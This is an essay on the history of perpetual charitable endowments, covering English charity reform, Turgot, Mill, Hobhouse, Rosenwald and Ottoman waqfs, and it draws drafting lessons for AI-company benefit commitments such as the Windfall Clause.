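Unlike Franklin, most English founders set no end date for their funds, and by the middle of the nineteenth century thousands of English charities were still following the instructions of people long dead. Many handed out *doles*, small gifts of money, bread or coal to the poor of one parish. Others ran schools. In 1805 the trustees of Leeds Grammar School wanted to use its endowment to teach modern languages and mathematics, which were more useful to a town of merchants than Latin and Greek. Lord Eldon, the judge who allowed the leper hospital to become an infirmary, would not let them change the character of the school, because its founder had provided for a grammar school, which meant one that taught the classical languages.

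Parishes in the City of London, the small historic centre of the capital, owned land and houses that earlier residents had left for the local poor. As offices and warehouses replaced homes, the number of residents fell by more than half between 1851 and 1881, while rents rose. Some parishes ended up with far more charitable income than they could spend on their poor residents.

Other charities had ignored their founders' wishes. Christ's Hospital, a large charity school in London, was meant for both sexes. When the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote about it in 1869, it was educating 1,192 boys and 18 girls.

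### The Acts of 1869 and 1883

Judges could do little about this, because the English cy-près doctrine then let them change a charity's purpose only if it was impossible or impracticable, and doles could still easily be given out. Reformers turned to Parliament. A royal commission on secondary schools proposed combining the endowments in each district to create fewer, larger schools, and spending most of the money on higher education for poor children who had done well at elementary school. Mill thought no single measure would do more to reduce resentment between classes.

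The Endowed Schools Act 1869 did not go that far, but it appointed three commissioners who could write a new scheme for almost any endowed school without first proving that the old purpose had failed. They had to extend the benefits to girls as far as was convenient. They could change endowments less than fifty years old only if the governors agreed.

The commissioners could also convert some older charities to education if the governors consented. These included charities for doles, marriage portions, loans, apprenticeship fees and the redemption of captives, and any charity whose purpose had become insignificant compared with the size of its endowment. Thomas Betton's charity for captives and Franklin's for apprentices would both have qualified.

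The poor often lost out under the new schemes. Many founders had promised free schooling to the children of a particular town, but the schemes tended to charge fees and offer scholarships by examination. A labourer's son who would once have had a free place now had to compete for it, sometimes against boys whose parents could pay for better preparation. Girls and able children from elsewhere gained. Even if the new schools taught better, the reform took something from people who had a claim under the founder's words and gave it to people who did not.

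The governors of wealthy charities could defend themselves better. The Lord Mayor and aldermen of London ran Emanuel Hospital, a Westminster charity with a school and almshouses, and campaigned against the commissioners' plans for it. The House of Lords rejected the first scheme in 1871. Three years later a new Conservative government abolished the three commissioners and gave their work to the Charity Commission.

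Under the City of London Parochial Charities Act 1883, officials separated the parish money meant for churches from the rest. Five large parishes kept their own charities, and the general funds of more than a hundred others went into a common pool for poorer people throughout London. The City Parochial Foundation, which took over the pool in 1891, helped pay for polytechnics that taught trades to working people in the evenings. It is now called Trust for London.

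Parliament had done for London what the San Francisco Foundation later asked a California judge to do for the Bay Area. The City's remaining parishioners and the vestries that had managed the money lost control of it. Elected politicians could weigh that loss against the needs of the rest of London, whereas Judge Thompson would not hear evidence about the neighbouring counties. But a legislature could also misuse this power, and writers had been arguing about that danger for more than a century.

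### Turgot's case against foundations

Anne Robert Jacques Turgot, later France's finance minister, wrote the most thorough attack on permanent charities. His article "Fondation" appeared in 1757 in the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work edited by Denis Diderot, and a translation is in *Encyclopedic Liberty*.

Turgot first doubted that founders knew what they were doing, since a charity could treat a symptom and make the cause worse. Homes for "repentant women" admitted only those who could prove they had led a debauched life, so that the money would serve its proper purpose, but did nothing about the reasons women entered that life. He also claimed that poverty was worst in the parts of Spain and Italy where free relief was most plentiful, because it paid people not to work. This is weak evidence, since poor places may also attract more charity.

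Turgot's next argument has lasted better. Even if a founder chooses well, their enthusiasm cannot pass down the generations to the people paid to carry out the work. He described a visitor horrified on first entering a hospital ward, while the staff walked about it bored and gossiping. A guaranteed income removes the staff's reason to try harder. Inspectors do not solve the problem, because they also become lazy or corrupt and need inspecting themselves.

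Inflation could also destroy a charity while leaving its managers in place. A hospital that relied on fixed payments would close beds as the payments lost value, but go on paying its chaplains. By Turgot's figures, a fixed payment of one pound had originally meant twelve ounces of silver, and by 1757 it was worth less than a seventy-third of that. Silver also bought only a third as much as it had before Europeans reached America, so the payment had lost more than 99.5% of its value.

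Finally, even a well-run charity with sound finances would outlive the need for it. Europe was still full of leper hospitals although leprosy had almost disappeared. People who profited from an obsolete charity defended it, and officials were slow to notice that it was useless and even slower to act.

Turgot preferred voluntary associations, in which people paid subscriptions for a need they could see and stopped when it ended or the managers wasted the money. He admired the town of Bayeux, where residents had joined together to find work for beggars who could work and alms for those who could not. He thought the government could redirect or abolish the old foundations as it liked. He wrote that founders had no right to "chain to their capricious wills the generations that had still to be ...".

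### Mill's fixed term

Mill agreed that the state could change an old endowment, but he wanted limits on that power. He had first argued for the state's right in an 1833 essay, "Corporation and Church Property". By 1869 he thought that argument had been won, and his article "Endowments" warned against giving the state too much control. Joshua Fitch, a school inspector, had suggested making it illegal to leave money for any public purpose except through a body under public control. Mill replied that this would give whoever held a majority in Parliament a monopoly on education and charity.

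Mill proposed that the law should protect a founder's instructions for a fixed term and then let the state change them. He thought the term should cover the period a person could reasonably be expected to foresee, and mentioned fifty or a hundred years without settling on a length. During the term, the state could not redirect money merely because somebody had thought of a better use. It could set aside the founder's wishes only to prevent clear public harm, which Mill thought doles caused by encouraging dependence. Even when it intervened, the state should keep the same beneficiaries, for instance by paying for a school for the children of the people who would have received alms.

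When the term ended, the state could choose an entirely new purpose. The only restriction was that the new purpose had to be permanent, so that a government short of money would not be tempted to spend the endowment on its running costs.

The protection mattered because majorities tend to dislike unusual gifts. Mill gave the example of a man who left money for an animal hospital, to the amusement of the newspapers. Mill pointed out that nobody in Europe had founded such a hospital and that it could benefit medicine as well as animals. If gifts needed the majority's approval, it would never exist. He wrote that progress required "variety, not uniformity", and that an experiment needs time to succeed or fail. A century of protection would often be long enough for a good idea to become ordinary, after which the endowment could serve another purpose.

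Mill also thought endowed schools could improve other schools. Competition works when customers can pay, care about quality and can judge it, and he believed many parents met none of these conditions for schooling. A few excellent schools that did not depend on fees would give parents a standard for comparison.

*Mr Mill on Endowments*, published in the Spectator while a parliamentary committee was considering the Endowed Schools Bill, predicted that Mill's moderation would help the reformers more than their opponents. The resulting Act was looser than Mill's plan in one respect, because it let commissioners rewrite the terms of older school endowments whenever they thought they could improve them. But it protected gifts less than fifty years old, a period within the range Mill had suggested.

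### Hobhouse and the rights of the living

Arthur Hobhouse, a barrister and one of the three commissioners, collected his lectures in *The Dead Hand* (1880). He wanted the public to be able to refuse a gift, a possibility founders rarely considered, and property always to have a living owner who could manage it according to present needs. The Spectator thought he might have overstated the case but was glad somebody had made it, because England was unlikely to start giving founders' wishes too little weight.

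Hobhouse's position leaves less room for unusual gifts than Mill's. If a living authority can revise a charity from the first day, the founder of an animal hospital depends on that authority caring about animals. Mill's fixed term avoids this, but it lets money go to a bad purpose for some years.

The moral idea behind both proposals was much older. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it without being bound by the last. The Spectator printed almost the same principle in 1847. In *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, Lechterman (2023) identifies a further problem with charitable gifts. We tolerate our neighbours' causes partly because they tolerate ours, but people living in 2100 will have to live with the causes we endow and cannot impose theirs on us.

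The philosopher Lam notes that we would never let the dead vote, yet the law helps them direct trillions of dollars. For example, a man can leave money to his wife on the condition that she smokes at least five cigarettes a day.

Lechterman objects to control by the dead to the extent that they could not judge the conditions in which their instructions would apply. He does not conclude that permanent gifts should be illegal, but he thinks the law should stop the dead from restricting later generations on the basis of beliefs that have turned out to be false. He considers the loosening of cy-près a step in that direction, but not enough. His test is more useful than asking whether a founder is dead, because it explains why a gift to restore a cathedral may be harmless after three centuries while a plan to train workers for a particular trade may be harmful after ten years.

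### The rule against perpetuities

The law had already limited dead-hand control by families, and Mill thought this made the freedom it gave to charities hard to defend. This limit, the *rule against perpetuities*, grew out of English cases about landowners who tried to keep estates in the family for ever. In its traditional form, the rule makes a future gift void unless the gift is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when it was made.

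Suppose a man dies leaving shares to his daughter for life and then to the first of her children to become a doctor. The daughter might have a baby after his death, everyone now alive might die, and the baby might qualify as a doctor at 30. Because that is possible, the gift to the future doctor is void, even if the daughter already has a son at medical school. A gift to the first of her children to reach 21 would be valid, since any child of hers must reach that age, if at all, within 21 years of her death. (The law allows for pregnancy.)

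The rule against perpetuities limits how long ownership can remain uncertain. A gift to charity usually satisfies it because the charity receives the property at once. Charities can last for ever because they are exempt from a separate principle, which stops people from tying up money for a private purpose indefinitely.

Charities are only partly exempt from the rule against perpetuities. A gift that passes from one charity to another can take effect at any time, but a gift that starts in private hands and reaches charity only if some event occurs must normally satisfy the rule. For example, a company might put shares in a trust for its staff and direct that they pass to charity when artificial general intelligence arrives. Under the traditional rule, that direction could be void, because nobody can be certain when that will happen. Only human lives count towards the rule's time limit, not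 the company's existence, so if the document refers to no lives, the limit is 21 years.

Legislatures have relaxed the rule against perpetuities. England now uses a fixed period of 125 years, and many American states have lengthened or abolished the limit. The rule usually doesn't cover a simple contract to pay money, because such a contract gives nobody a right to particular property. But a drafter who wants shares to transfer on a distant trigger should first check the law of the chosen state, or give the shares to a charity immediately and make only their use depend on the trigger.

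### Would donors stop giving?

Defenders of founders' wishes often argue that people will give less if later generations can change the terms. Hobhouse's side replied that the Reformation began with wholesale attacks on endowments but ended with a great many new ones, and the Spectator thought this a good answer. Henry VIII had closed the monasteries and taken their property, yet English people went on to found schools and almshouses in large numbers.

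This shows that giving can survive even outright confiscation, though confiscation may still have done harm. The monasteries had fed and housed the poor, so closing them created needs that new donors then met. Nobody knows how much those donors would have given if the Crown had left the monasteries alone.

If a donor values each year's good works 5% less than the previous year's, everything a permanent fund does after its first fifty years accounts for only about 8% of its value to that donor, and everything after a century accounts for less than 1%. A rule that let the state revise the purpose after a hundred years would hardly affect that donor. A donor who discounts the future at only 1% a year places 37% of the value after the first century and might be put off. Mill's fixed term would therefore most discourage donors who care about distant generations, and they may also be the ones most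 attached to a particular plan.

Uncertainty probably matters more than the length of the term. Donors can plan around a fifty-year limit if they know their instructions will hold until then, but not if they think any official might rewrite them next year.

### A power to revise and a power to seize

The other main defence of founders is that a state with the power to reform obsolete charities also has the power to take useful ones. *Perpetual Foundations* (2020), a blog post about Mill's 1833 essay, points out that attacks on permanent endowments had long been used to justify taking the property of Catholic churches, hospitals and monasteries. Mill openly extended the argument to the Church of England, which was obstructing reforms he supported. Although he wrote about the dead, living clergymen would have lost their income. The post raises the question of whether critics today would accept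 a government that redirected Harvard's endowment to whatever purposes the party in power preferred.

French history supports the warning. In November 1789, thirty-two years after Turgot's article, the National Assembly put the Church's property at the disposal of the nation because the state was close to bankruptcy. Much of the property went to back a new paper currency. Mill's requirement that a revised endowment keep a permanent purpose would have ruled this out, though it might have been impossible to enforce against a revolutionary assembly.

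England's own reforms were less drastic, which suggests that the method of reform matters. Officials had to publish a scheme for each charity, people could object, and Parliament could reject it, as the Lords did with Emanuel Hospital. These steps slowed reform and gave well-connected governors an advantage over poor families, but they also kept the money in charity.

In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich gives a modern version of Mill's argument about variety. He regards foundations as a tax-subsidised way for the rich to have a louder voice, with little accountability and with preferences that last for ever. But he defends them if they pay for long experiments in social policy, because politicians facing an election every few years have little reason to fund a twenty-year trial. This defence does not justify continuing a programme after the experiment has produced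 an answer.

### Rosenwald's deadline

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune running the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought founders should solve the problem themselves by spending the money, and he required his foundation to close within 25 years of his death. He paid for schools for Black children in the segregated South, on condition that residents and local authorities contributed too. By the time he died in 1932, 36% of Black children in the South were attending or had attended one of them, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Protecting Your Legacy* (2022).

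In a 1929 magazine article, Julius Rosenwald argued that trustees of permanent funds become cautious and care more about preserving the capital than using it. He also trusted later generations to be generous enough to meet their own needs. American universities mostly took the opposite view, and in *Forever is a Long Time*, Thelin and Trollinger (2010) question the habit of keeping endowments forever and spending only the yearly interest and dividends.

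A charity that must close by a set date can spend more each year than a permanent one. With returns of 5% a year, a $100 million fund can pay out $5 million a year forever or about $7.1 million a year for 25 years. The choice depends on whether money will do more good now than later. Rosenwald had good reason to think early spending would do more good for schools in the segregated South.

The Rosenwald Fund closed in 1948, nine years before its deadline. Much of its money had been in Sears shares, which lost most of their value after the crash of 1929, and the trustees struggled to meet promises they had already made. A fund that plans to spend everything has less time to wait for prices to recover, so it has more reason to sell its founder's shares early.

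Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?* objects that any legal time limit is arbitrary. If the aim is to follow donors' wishes as strictly as possible, it argues, the limit might as well be zero, forcing donors to give everything away while they are alive. This is a fair criticism of a single limit for every foundation, but less so of a limit that a founder chooses for a particular purpose. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* adds that a deadline can help an organisation keep to its principles, since without one it may survive in name only.

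### When the founder is a living company

The phrase "dead hand," a translation of the French *mortmain*, originally described institutions rather than dead people. In medieval England, the king collected payments when a landholder died and an heir took over. These payments stopped once a monastery owned the land, because a monastery never died, and in 1279 Edward I banned transfers of land to religious bodies. The concern was an owner that could hold property indefinitely, and a company fits that description at least as well as Beryl Buck does.

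Jefferson's claim that the dead have no rights doesn't apply while a company is still trading, but Lechterman's test does, because it concerns what founders could know. Directors who write a promise in 2026 about the economy of 2060 will be guessing even if the company survives. If it does, a court can ask what they meant, but they may have retired, and their successors will have money at stake. Unlike a dead founder, the company could profit from cy-près, for example by persuading a judge that its original purpose is best served by grants to schools that buy its products. A court should therefore treat the company's later opinion as evidence of the purpose, not as a veto, and the terms should forbid any revision that benefits the company.

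The argument about incentives is weaker for companies than for people. Buck cared about Marin, whereas shareholders mostly care how much the company gives away, and changing the beneficiaries from translators to accountants does not alter that amount. A company would have good reason to object if a later authority could increase the amount or use the money to fund its competitors. A drafter could prohibit both and leave the other terms open to revision without making many companies less willing to sign.

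Mill's case for variety also loses force as the gift grows. Without adjusting for inflation, the OpenAI Foundation now holds about a quarter of the $641 billion that, according to Lechterman, all American private foundations together held in 2011. Unlike an animal hospital, a fund that large can dominate a field of research and discourage the unusual ideas Mill wanted to protect. Dividing a commitment among several independent charities with different purposes would do more for variety.

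The danger of seizure, however, grows with a fund's size, because a government with a deficit will notice one worth $167 billion. Mill's requirement of a permanent charitable purpose is worth copying, but a clause in a founder's document cannot stop a legislature from changing the law.

Turgot's preference for subscriptions suits AI benefit commitments poorly. His associations were kept accountable by having many subscribers, any of whom could stop paying. When one company is the only subscriber, its power to stop paying protects the company, not the public. Hobhouse's right of refusal is a better fit, because a company might offer the public free use of its own AI instead of money, and an independent recipient should be able to decline.

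Rosenwald's deadline needs a different starting point for a company, which has no date of death and may receive its windfall late. A fund that had to close in 2051 could not distribute profits earned in 2060. The terms could instead require trustees to spend each payment within 25 years of receiving it. Trustees would then have until 2085 to spend money received in 2060, under instructions that people in 2060 had been able to revise.

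## Ottoman waqfs: fixed instructions and how they were evaded

Unlike Rosenwald, the founder of a *waqf*, an endowment under Islamic law, had to set it up to last forever. For about a thousand years, waqfs paid for mosques, schools, hospitals and soup kitchens across the Middle East. Some also funded picnics for guild members, rare roses, a lighthouse on the Black Sea and the care of storks.

Timur Kuran argued in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) that waqf founders' fixed instructions eventually did serious harm to the region's economy. Several historians think people got around the instructions well enough. Both sides have evidence that is useful for writing a lasting promise.

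### Founder, manager and judge

To create a waqf, a man or woman permanently gave up a piece of property, originally always land or buildings, and named the purpose its income would serve. After that, nobody was supposed to sell the property, give it away or inherit it. The founder usually put the instructions in a deed. A manager, the *mutawalli*, collected the rents, hired staff and paid for repairs. Founders could take this job themselves, draw a salary and choose their successors. The local judge, the *kadi*, enforced the deed and could dismiss a manager who stole or neglected his duties.

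Beneficiaries had no right to choose the waqf's manager or see his accounts, according to Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*. The manager answered to the founder, who had usually died, and to a judge who might have many other waqfs to supervise.

Jurists disagreed about whether a founder could revoke his waqf. Abu Hanifa, whose school of law the Ottomans followed, thought that he could, unless a judge had ruled on the matter. Ottoman founders therefore staged lawsuits. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca, 2010) describes one from 1676 in Bursa, a city in north-western Turkey. Mehmed Ali gave a manager 50 gurush, a silver coin, to fund a yearly banquet for poor Muslims, and then demanded the money back. The manager refused, the judge ruled against Mehmed Ali, and the waqf became irrevocable, as both men had intended. While everyone involved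 still agrees, an AI company could similarly ask a court to confirm that it cannot reclaim the shares it has given.

### A bargain with rulers

Rulers who needed money often confiscated private wealth, and officials who fell out of favour could lose everything. Waqf property was safer because people regarded it as sacred, so a ruler who took it would look impious. Kuran calls the waqf a "credible commitment device", meaning an arrangement that makes a promise believable because breaking it would harm whoever made it. Founders got security, and in return they paid for services that rulers would otherwise have had to provide or do without. This exchange was not negotiated, but high officials owned much of the land and had good reason to support rules that protected it.

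Founders could also keep much of the wealth for their families by employing relatives and directing income to a favourite child, even though Islamic inheritance law let people choose the heirs to only a third of their estates. In a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs that Kuran cites, 18% were purely charitable, 7% served only the founder's family, and 75% did both. An AI company that shares part of its gains may similarly hope that governments will leave the rest alone.

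The protection usually held. At least six rulers of Egypt tried to seize major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before the Ottoman conquest of 1517, and judges largely stopped them. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs in the 1470s to help pay for his army, but his son gave them back.

So much property went into waqfs that they became a large part of the economy. By one estimate, about 20,000 Ottoman waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue at the end of the eighteenth century. Waqfs owned half the farmland in Algeria in the mid-nineteenth century and a third of it in Tunisia in 1883.

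Some of the most striking figures are doubtful. In 2001 Kuran wrote that waqfs held three-quarters of Turkey's arable land in 1923. In a 2013 paper he gave the same fraction for 1800, based on the opinions and reports of officials. Studies that sampled Ottoman records are a better guide, and they found that waqfs received about 27% of the tax revenue of Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey, in the 1530s and again in the seventeenth century, and about 16% in the nineteenth.

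### Static perpetuity

Kuran uses the term *static perpetuity* for the rule that a waqf's purpose and management stay as the founder fixed them. He illustrates it with a caravanserai, an inn for travelling merchants and their animals. A founder endows land to build and maintain the inn, and two centuries later the merchants start using a different road. The money would be better spent on a port, or at least on an inn along the new road. The manager can do neither unless the founder allowed it, so for some time the rents from the land go on maintaining an empty building.

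Every waqf had the relief of the poor as its final purpose, so the income from the caravanserai's land would eventually support a shelter or a soup kitchen. A judge applying cy-près would have looked for a purpose close to the founder's, such as helping travellers. The Islamic rule needed no evidence of what the founder had wanted, and it did not return the money to the founder's heirs.

The drawback is that poor relief grew with the number of failed charities, whether or not there were more poor people. By the end of the eighteenth century, waqf kitchens in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day, and some scholars have blamed the system for creating an idle class. Kuran raises this only as a possibility. Istanbul had about 700,000 residents, so the kitchens fed at most about 4% of them, which is weak evidence of excess in a large eighteenth-century city.

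Founders could choose a temporary purpose, though jurists argued about it. If a founder left money for the victims of a particular flood, the manager could later help victims of the next flood, or of some other disaster if no flood came. He could not build a dam, because preventing floods was a new purpose. A fund for workers who have lost their jobs to AI could face the same problem if its trustees wanted to retrain people before they were laid off.

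Static perpetuity also applied to small decisions. If a founder wrote that a farm should grow cabbages, the manager could not plant apple trees. If the founder had budgeted for salaries but not repairs, the manager could not cut salaries to mend the roof. Small waqfs that maintained neighbouring stretches of road could not pool their money to do the work more cheaply unless their founders had planned for it.

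Founders accepted fixed instructions because they expected the world to change slowly and worried more about dishonest managers than about the instructions becoming outdated. Once people came to see the rule as sacred, few wanted to attack it openly.

### One round of changes

Ottoman lawyers knew that conditions could change, and the typical deed included a standard list of changes that the manager could make. But unless the founder had provided otherwise, the manager could use the list only once. If the manager of a school's endowment exchanged an orchard for a row of shops in 1600, and the shops lost their customers in 1700, his successor had no power to exchange them. A manager also had to guess whether a problem was bad enough to justify using the only chance.

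An AI commitment that let its trustees revise the purpose only once would have the same defect. Allowing a revision every twenty-five years would still limit how often the purpose could change, but later trustees would also be able to revise it.

Some judges accepted deeds in which founders kept the right to make as many changes as they liked. That right ended when the founder died, but a company that reserved a similar right could hold it for as long as the company existed.

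Exchanging one waqf asset for another, called *istibdal*, changed how the waqf raised money but not its purpose, so it resembles the deviation that an American court might approve. Some schools of Islamic law did not allow it, and the others required a judge's supervision. If the deed did not mention exchange, the usual presumption was that the manager could exchange a property only when it had stopped earning anything, so a farm that earned a tenth of what it should have could not be exchanged.

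Exchanges could work very well where founders had permitted them. The historian Miriam Hoexter found that managers of an Algiers waqf that supported Mecca and Medina enlarged its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries by buying, selling and swapping property.

Exchanges were also an easy way to steal. A manager could trade the waqf's good farm for a relative's poor one and bribe the judge to approve it. In the early sixteenth century, a judge in Cairo ruled that the land under al-Azhar, a famous mosque and centre of learning, could go to a buyer who wanted to build a mansion.

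A bad exchange is easier to detect when the asset has a public price. If trustees sell listed shares, anyone can compare the sale price with the market price. If they swap shares in a private AI company for a promise of computing power, the public has to rely on a valuation. A drafter could therefore freely allow open-market sales and require an independent valuation for every other exchange.

### The soup kitchen in Jerusalem

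Hurrem Sultan, the wife of Suleiman the Magnificent, founded the Haseki Sultan waqf in Jerusalem in 1552. Its property included 26 villages, 11 flour mills, two soap works and two bathhouses, and the income funded a very large soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels. The founding document was 49 pages long, according to AramcoWorld's *Five Centuries of Jerusalem Soup*. Jerusalem Story's *Jerusalem's Public Kitchen*, which summarises a book by the historian Amy Singer, reports that in it Hurrem specified the staff and their salaries, some of the soup recipes, and a ration of one ladle of soup and two loaves per person at every meal.

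Almost immediately, so many poor people came that the manager could not keep to the ration. He did not want to turn anyone away from the sultan's kitchen, so he cut the two daily meals to one and made the portions smaller, except for widows. The bathhouses, which were supposed to bring in money, had to close whenever the city ran short of water.

Hurrem was much less precise about who should eat. She listed "the poor and the humble, the weak and the needy" and devout Muslims who lived near the holy places. Almost any Muslim in greater Jerusalem could claim to be weak or devout, and within a few generations many of the richest families drew an income from the waqf. An Ottoman governor got himself onto the payroll and used the waqf to reward his supporters.

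The government in Istanbul tried several times to shorten the list, but each time the managers went back to adding wealthy people, partly because the government itself benefited from keeping powerful local families happy.

In 1789, 237 years after Hurrem founded the waqf, some employees asked its manager to hire a money changer because it was handling more and more money. He decided against it because she had not provided for one, although the waqf could by then support rich families she would never have considered needy.

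The institution was strict about jobs and lax about recipients, and the deed worded the two differently. Hurrem had listed the jobs, so adding one would have been an obvious departure from the deed, but she had described the recipients with adjectives, which a manager could stretch without openly disobeying her. The people who gained from this were also in the best position to complain if he stopped.

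This case shows that an AI commitment needs more careful wording on eligibility than on administration. "The needy" is too loose, and a fixed dollar income limit would go out of date. A relative measure, such as the poorest tenth of households in a city, would have excluded the governor in any century. The commitment could let trustees decide how many clerks they need.

Hurrem's instructions failed to keep out the rich and made the waqf harder to run, but they also gave each generation a reason to keep the kitchen open. It still serves soup today, and few charities have lasted as long.

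### Cash waqfs and their managers

The rule that a waqf must consist of land or buildings prevented people whose wealth was in money from founding one. Ottoman courts had begun approving cash waqfs by the early fifteenth century, and by the sixteenth more than half of all new waqfs were cash waqfs. The manager lent the money out and spent the return on the founder's purpose. Because Islamic law forbids interest, the parties used legal devices, most commonly one in which the borrower put up his house as security and paid "rent" to keep living in it until he repaid the loan.

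Strict jurists objected that a waqf endowed with money could not last for ever, because money was too easy to lose. Cizakca tested this with the Bursa registers, which run from 1555 to 1823. One entry, for 1785, records a fund that helped the residents of a neighbourhood pay their taxes. It lent 2,729 gurush to 20 people, earned 257.5, spent 86.5 and added the remaining 171 to its capital.

Founders normally fixed the lending rate in the deed, and managers obeyed. Of 1,563 entries between 1667 and 1805, all but four had returns between 9% and 12%. Lenders in Istanbul were charging 25% in 1672. Anyone who borrowed 1,000 gurush in Bursa at 10.8% and lent it in Istanbul at 25% would have made 142 gurush a year, and the charity would have received none of that profit.

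Managers were well placed to do this because they decided who got the loans. Ahmet Efendi managed six funds in one district of Bursa in 1785 and had borrowed from four of them. Cizakca found that managers became more important as borrowers over the eighteenth century, and he concludes that they must have earned substantial sums from the difference in rates.

The evidence for those profits is weaker than it looks. The registers list borrowers only from 1749. By 1748 the rate in Istanbul had fallen to 10%, slightly below what the Bursa funds were charging, so there may have been nothing left to gain by relending there. Cizakca suggests that the managers' own lending might have helped to close the gap between the two cities' rates. Ahmet Efendi borrowed only 79 gurush in all, and his combined salary was 50.5. Managers probably did profit in the seventeenth century, when the gap was wide, but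 no borrowers' lists survive from then to confirm it. In a clearer case from Cyprus, a manager lent to the poor at 20% or 30%, although the founder had set the rate at 10%, and was accused of fraud in court.

The low rate saved a lot of money for borrowers who would otherwise have gone to a moneylender, and in 1767 the Bursa funds made roughly 6,600 loans in a city of perhaps 60,000 people. But a founder who wanted cheap credit for ordinary people could have provided it more reliably by setting the rate a few points below whatever moneylenders were charging and forbidding managers to borrow. Like a rate set that way, the Windfall Clause is tied to a changing quantity, in its case world output.

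Of 761 cash waqfs that Cizakca could follow individually, 148 (about 19%) lasted more than a century. At a steady rate of loss, half of those remaining would disappear every 42 years. Kuran attributes the low survival rate to the fixed rates. Cizakca considers it a relative success, because he missed some survivors when clerks left out the name of the neighbourhood, as they often did, and because nobody has counted how many waqfs of land and buildings lasted as long. Without that count, the argument between the jurists remains open.

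Cizakca also examined 36 of the long-lived funds and found that 29 had added to their original capital, either by saving part of the return or by receiving money from other waqfs. He thinks this helped them survive. It may have, but a fund that lasts a hundred years also has more time to receive additions, so the evidence would be stronger if it included funds that failed early.

### How tenants became owners

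Classical Islamic law limited leases of waqf buildings to one year and of waqf land to three. The limit protected the waqf, since a tenant who stayed too long might start to behave like an owner. But it also meant that no tenant would pay for repairs that might benefit the next one.

Managers got around the limit by signing a long contract that periodically lapsed for a few days and then resumed, or by signing a series of short contracts in one sitting. Tenants came to expect renewal at the original rent.

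Fires in Istanbul made the problem more urgent, because a waqf whose shops had burned down had no rent with which to rebuild them. A law of 1611–12 dealt with this through the *double rent*. The tenant paid roughly the value of the property at the start, and then a yearly rent of anything from a thirtieth to less than a hundredth of that sum. For a shop worth 3,000 gurush, this meant 3,000 at once and then between 27 and 100 a year, on a lease of up to 90 years.

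The waqf could now rebuild. But the tenant had paid about the shop's purchase price, and his grandchildren would probably regard it as theirs. Over time the authorities let tenants pass leases on during their lifetimes, and laws of 1833 and 1867 let children and then other relatives inherit them. The Turkish Republic later let tenants become full owners in return for a payment. Before the law allowed it, some families claimed ownership through bribery or force.

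How much property left the waqfs in this way is disputed, and some of it came back when the new owners founded waqfs of their own. Kuran accepts that the leases did some good by giving control of neglected buildings to people who would look after them. But the waqfs still lost control of property that nobody was allowed to sell, through a series of steps that each solved a real problem.

A ban on selling shares could fail in the same way. Trustees of an AI fund who are barred from selling its stock might still lend it, or sign away the votes for ninety years to raise cash in a bad year. A drafter who wants the fund to keep its influence over a company should limit the length of every such agreement, including renewals, and should let the trustees sell some shares openly in an emergency so that they don't need a disguised sale.

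### Was the system really rigid?

Kuran also argues that static perpetuity helped hold back the Middle East. By the nineteenth century, city residents wanted sewers, street lighting and piped water, which required coordination across whole cities. Waqfs could not merge or take on new tasks, so from the 1850s cities set up municipal governments on European models. Islamic law also had no equivalent of the corporation, an organisation that can own property and rewrite its own rules. Kuran thinks that if waqfs could have developed into something similar, the region might have had larger businesses and stronger checks on its rulers.

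Several historians, whose evidence Kuran sets out, have found far more flexibility than this suggests. Ronald Jennings showed that founders in sixteenth-century Trabzon sometimes told managers to use their own judgement in business, and that courts let waqfs adjust payments and offer long, cheap leases to tenants who would improve a property. Haim Gerber described a rich seventeenth-century mosque whose congregation had moved away. A Palestinian jurist, asked whether another mosque could have the endowment, replied that there was "room for disagreement and permission for individual interpretation". In effect he allowed a sensible transfer without asking what the founder had wanted.

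Cash waqfs may also have been more adaptable than Kuran argues. He holds that they mostly made small loans to consumers and could not grow into banks. But *Cash waqfs and commercial capital*, a study of Sarajevo in the 1580s, found that waqfs there financed large trading ventures with Venice, and suggests that they did so because the city had no other major lenders.

Kuran replies that a manager who has to find an ambiguity in the deed can make only the changes it allows. The manager also risks a lawsuit. Relatives who had lost their inheritance to a waqf had good reason to challenge it, and judges disagreed about whether to follow a founder's exact words or general intention. A single conjunction could decide a case. Some managers must have left bad arrangements alone to stay out of court, and since they never asked permission to change them, there is no record of the improvements they gave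 up.

This is a fair point about the limits of court records, but it makes Kuran's own claim hard to measure. If unattempted changes leave no trace, nobody can tell how many there were.

His other reply is that requiring people to bend the law for ordinary adjustments encourages corruption, because they lose respect for the law and honest managers become hard to tell from thieves. He cites an account from fourteenth-century Iran in which corrupt managers had taken over practically all the property of the 500 waqfs in Shiraz. He also cites a survey of perceived corruption from 2000, in which five Middle Eastern and North African countries averaged 4.3 and Western Europe averaged 7.7, with ten the cleanest score. The survey adds little to his argument, because five countries are too few and they differed from Western Europe in many ways unrelated to waqfs.

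English courts also held charities to outdated purposes, yet England industrialised first. Kuran accepts that the difference was one of degree. English founders and investors could use other legal forms when trusts did not suit them, and Parliament could overhaul old charities when judges would not. In the Middle East, anyone setting up a lasting private organisation had little choice but the waqf. Kuran's case is therefore more convincing when it blames the lack of other legal forms than when it blames static perpetuity alone.

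The narrower part of his argument, about who benefits from evasion, has better support. Evasion did not help everyone equally at the Jerusalem kitchen, where a governor could get onto the payroll through a generous reading of "needy", but employees who openly asked for a money changer did not get one. An AI commitment with no lawful way to change would probably favour insiders too, because they know which clauses are vague and can afford lawyers. If trustees had to publish each proposed change with their reasons and wait for objections, everyone else would have a chance to respond.

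Modern waqf laws have adopted much of what Kuran recommends. Countries including Egypt, Iran and Turkey now treat a waqf as a legal person, often with a board that can sell assets and change its spending. *The Islamic Waqf's Long Civic Shadow* (Kuran, 2023) describes the modern waqf as essentially a self-governing charitable corporation. If the Windfall Trust became a waqf, as it has considered doing, it would be more like the OpenAI Foundation than Hurrem's soup kitchen.

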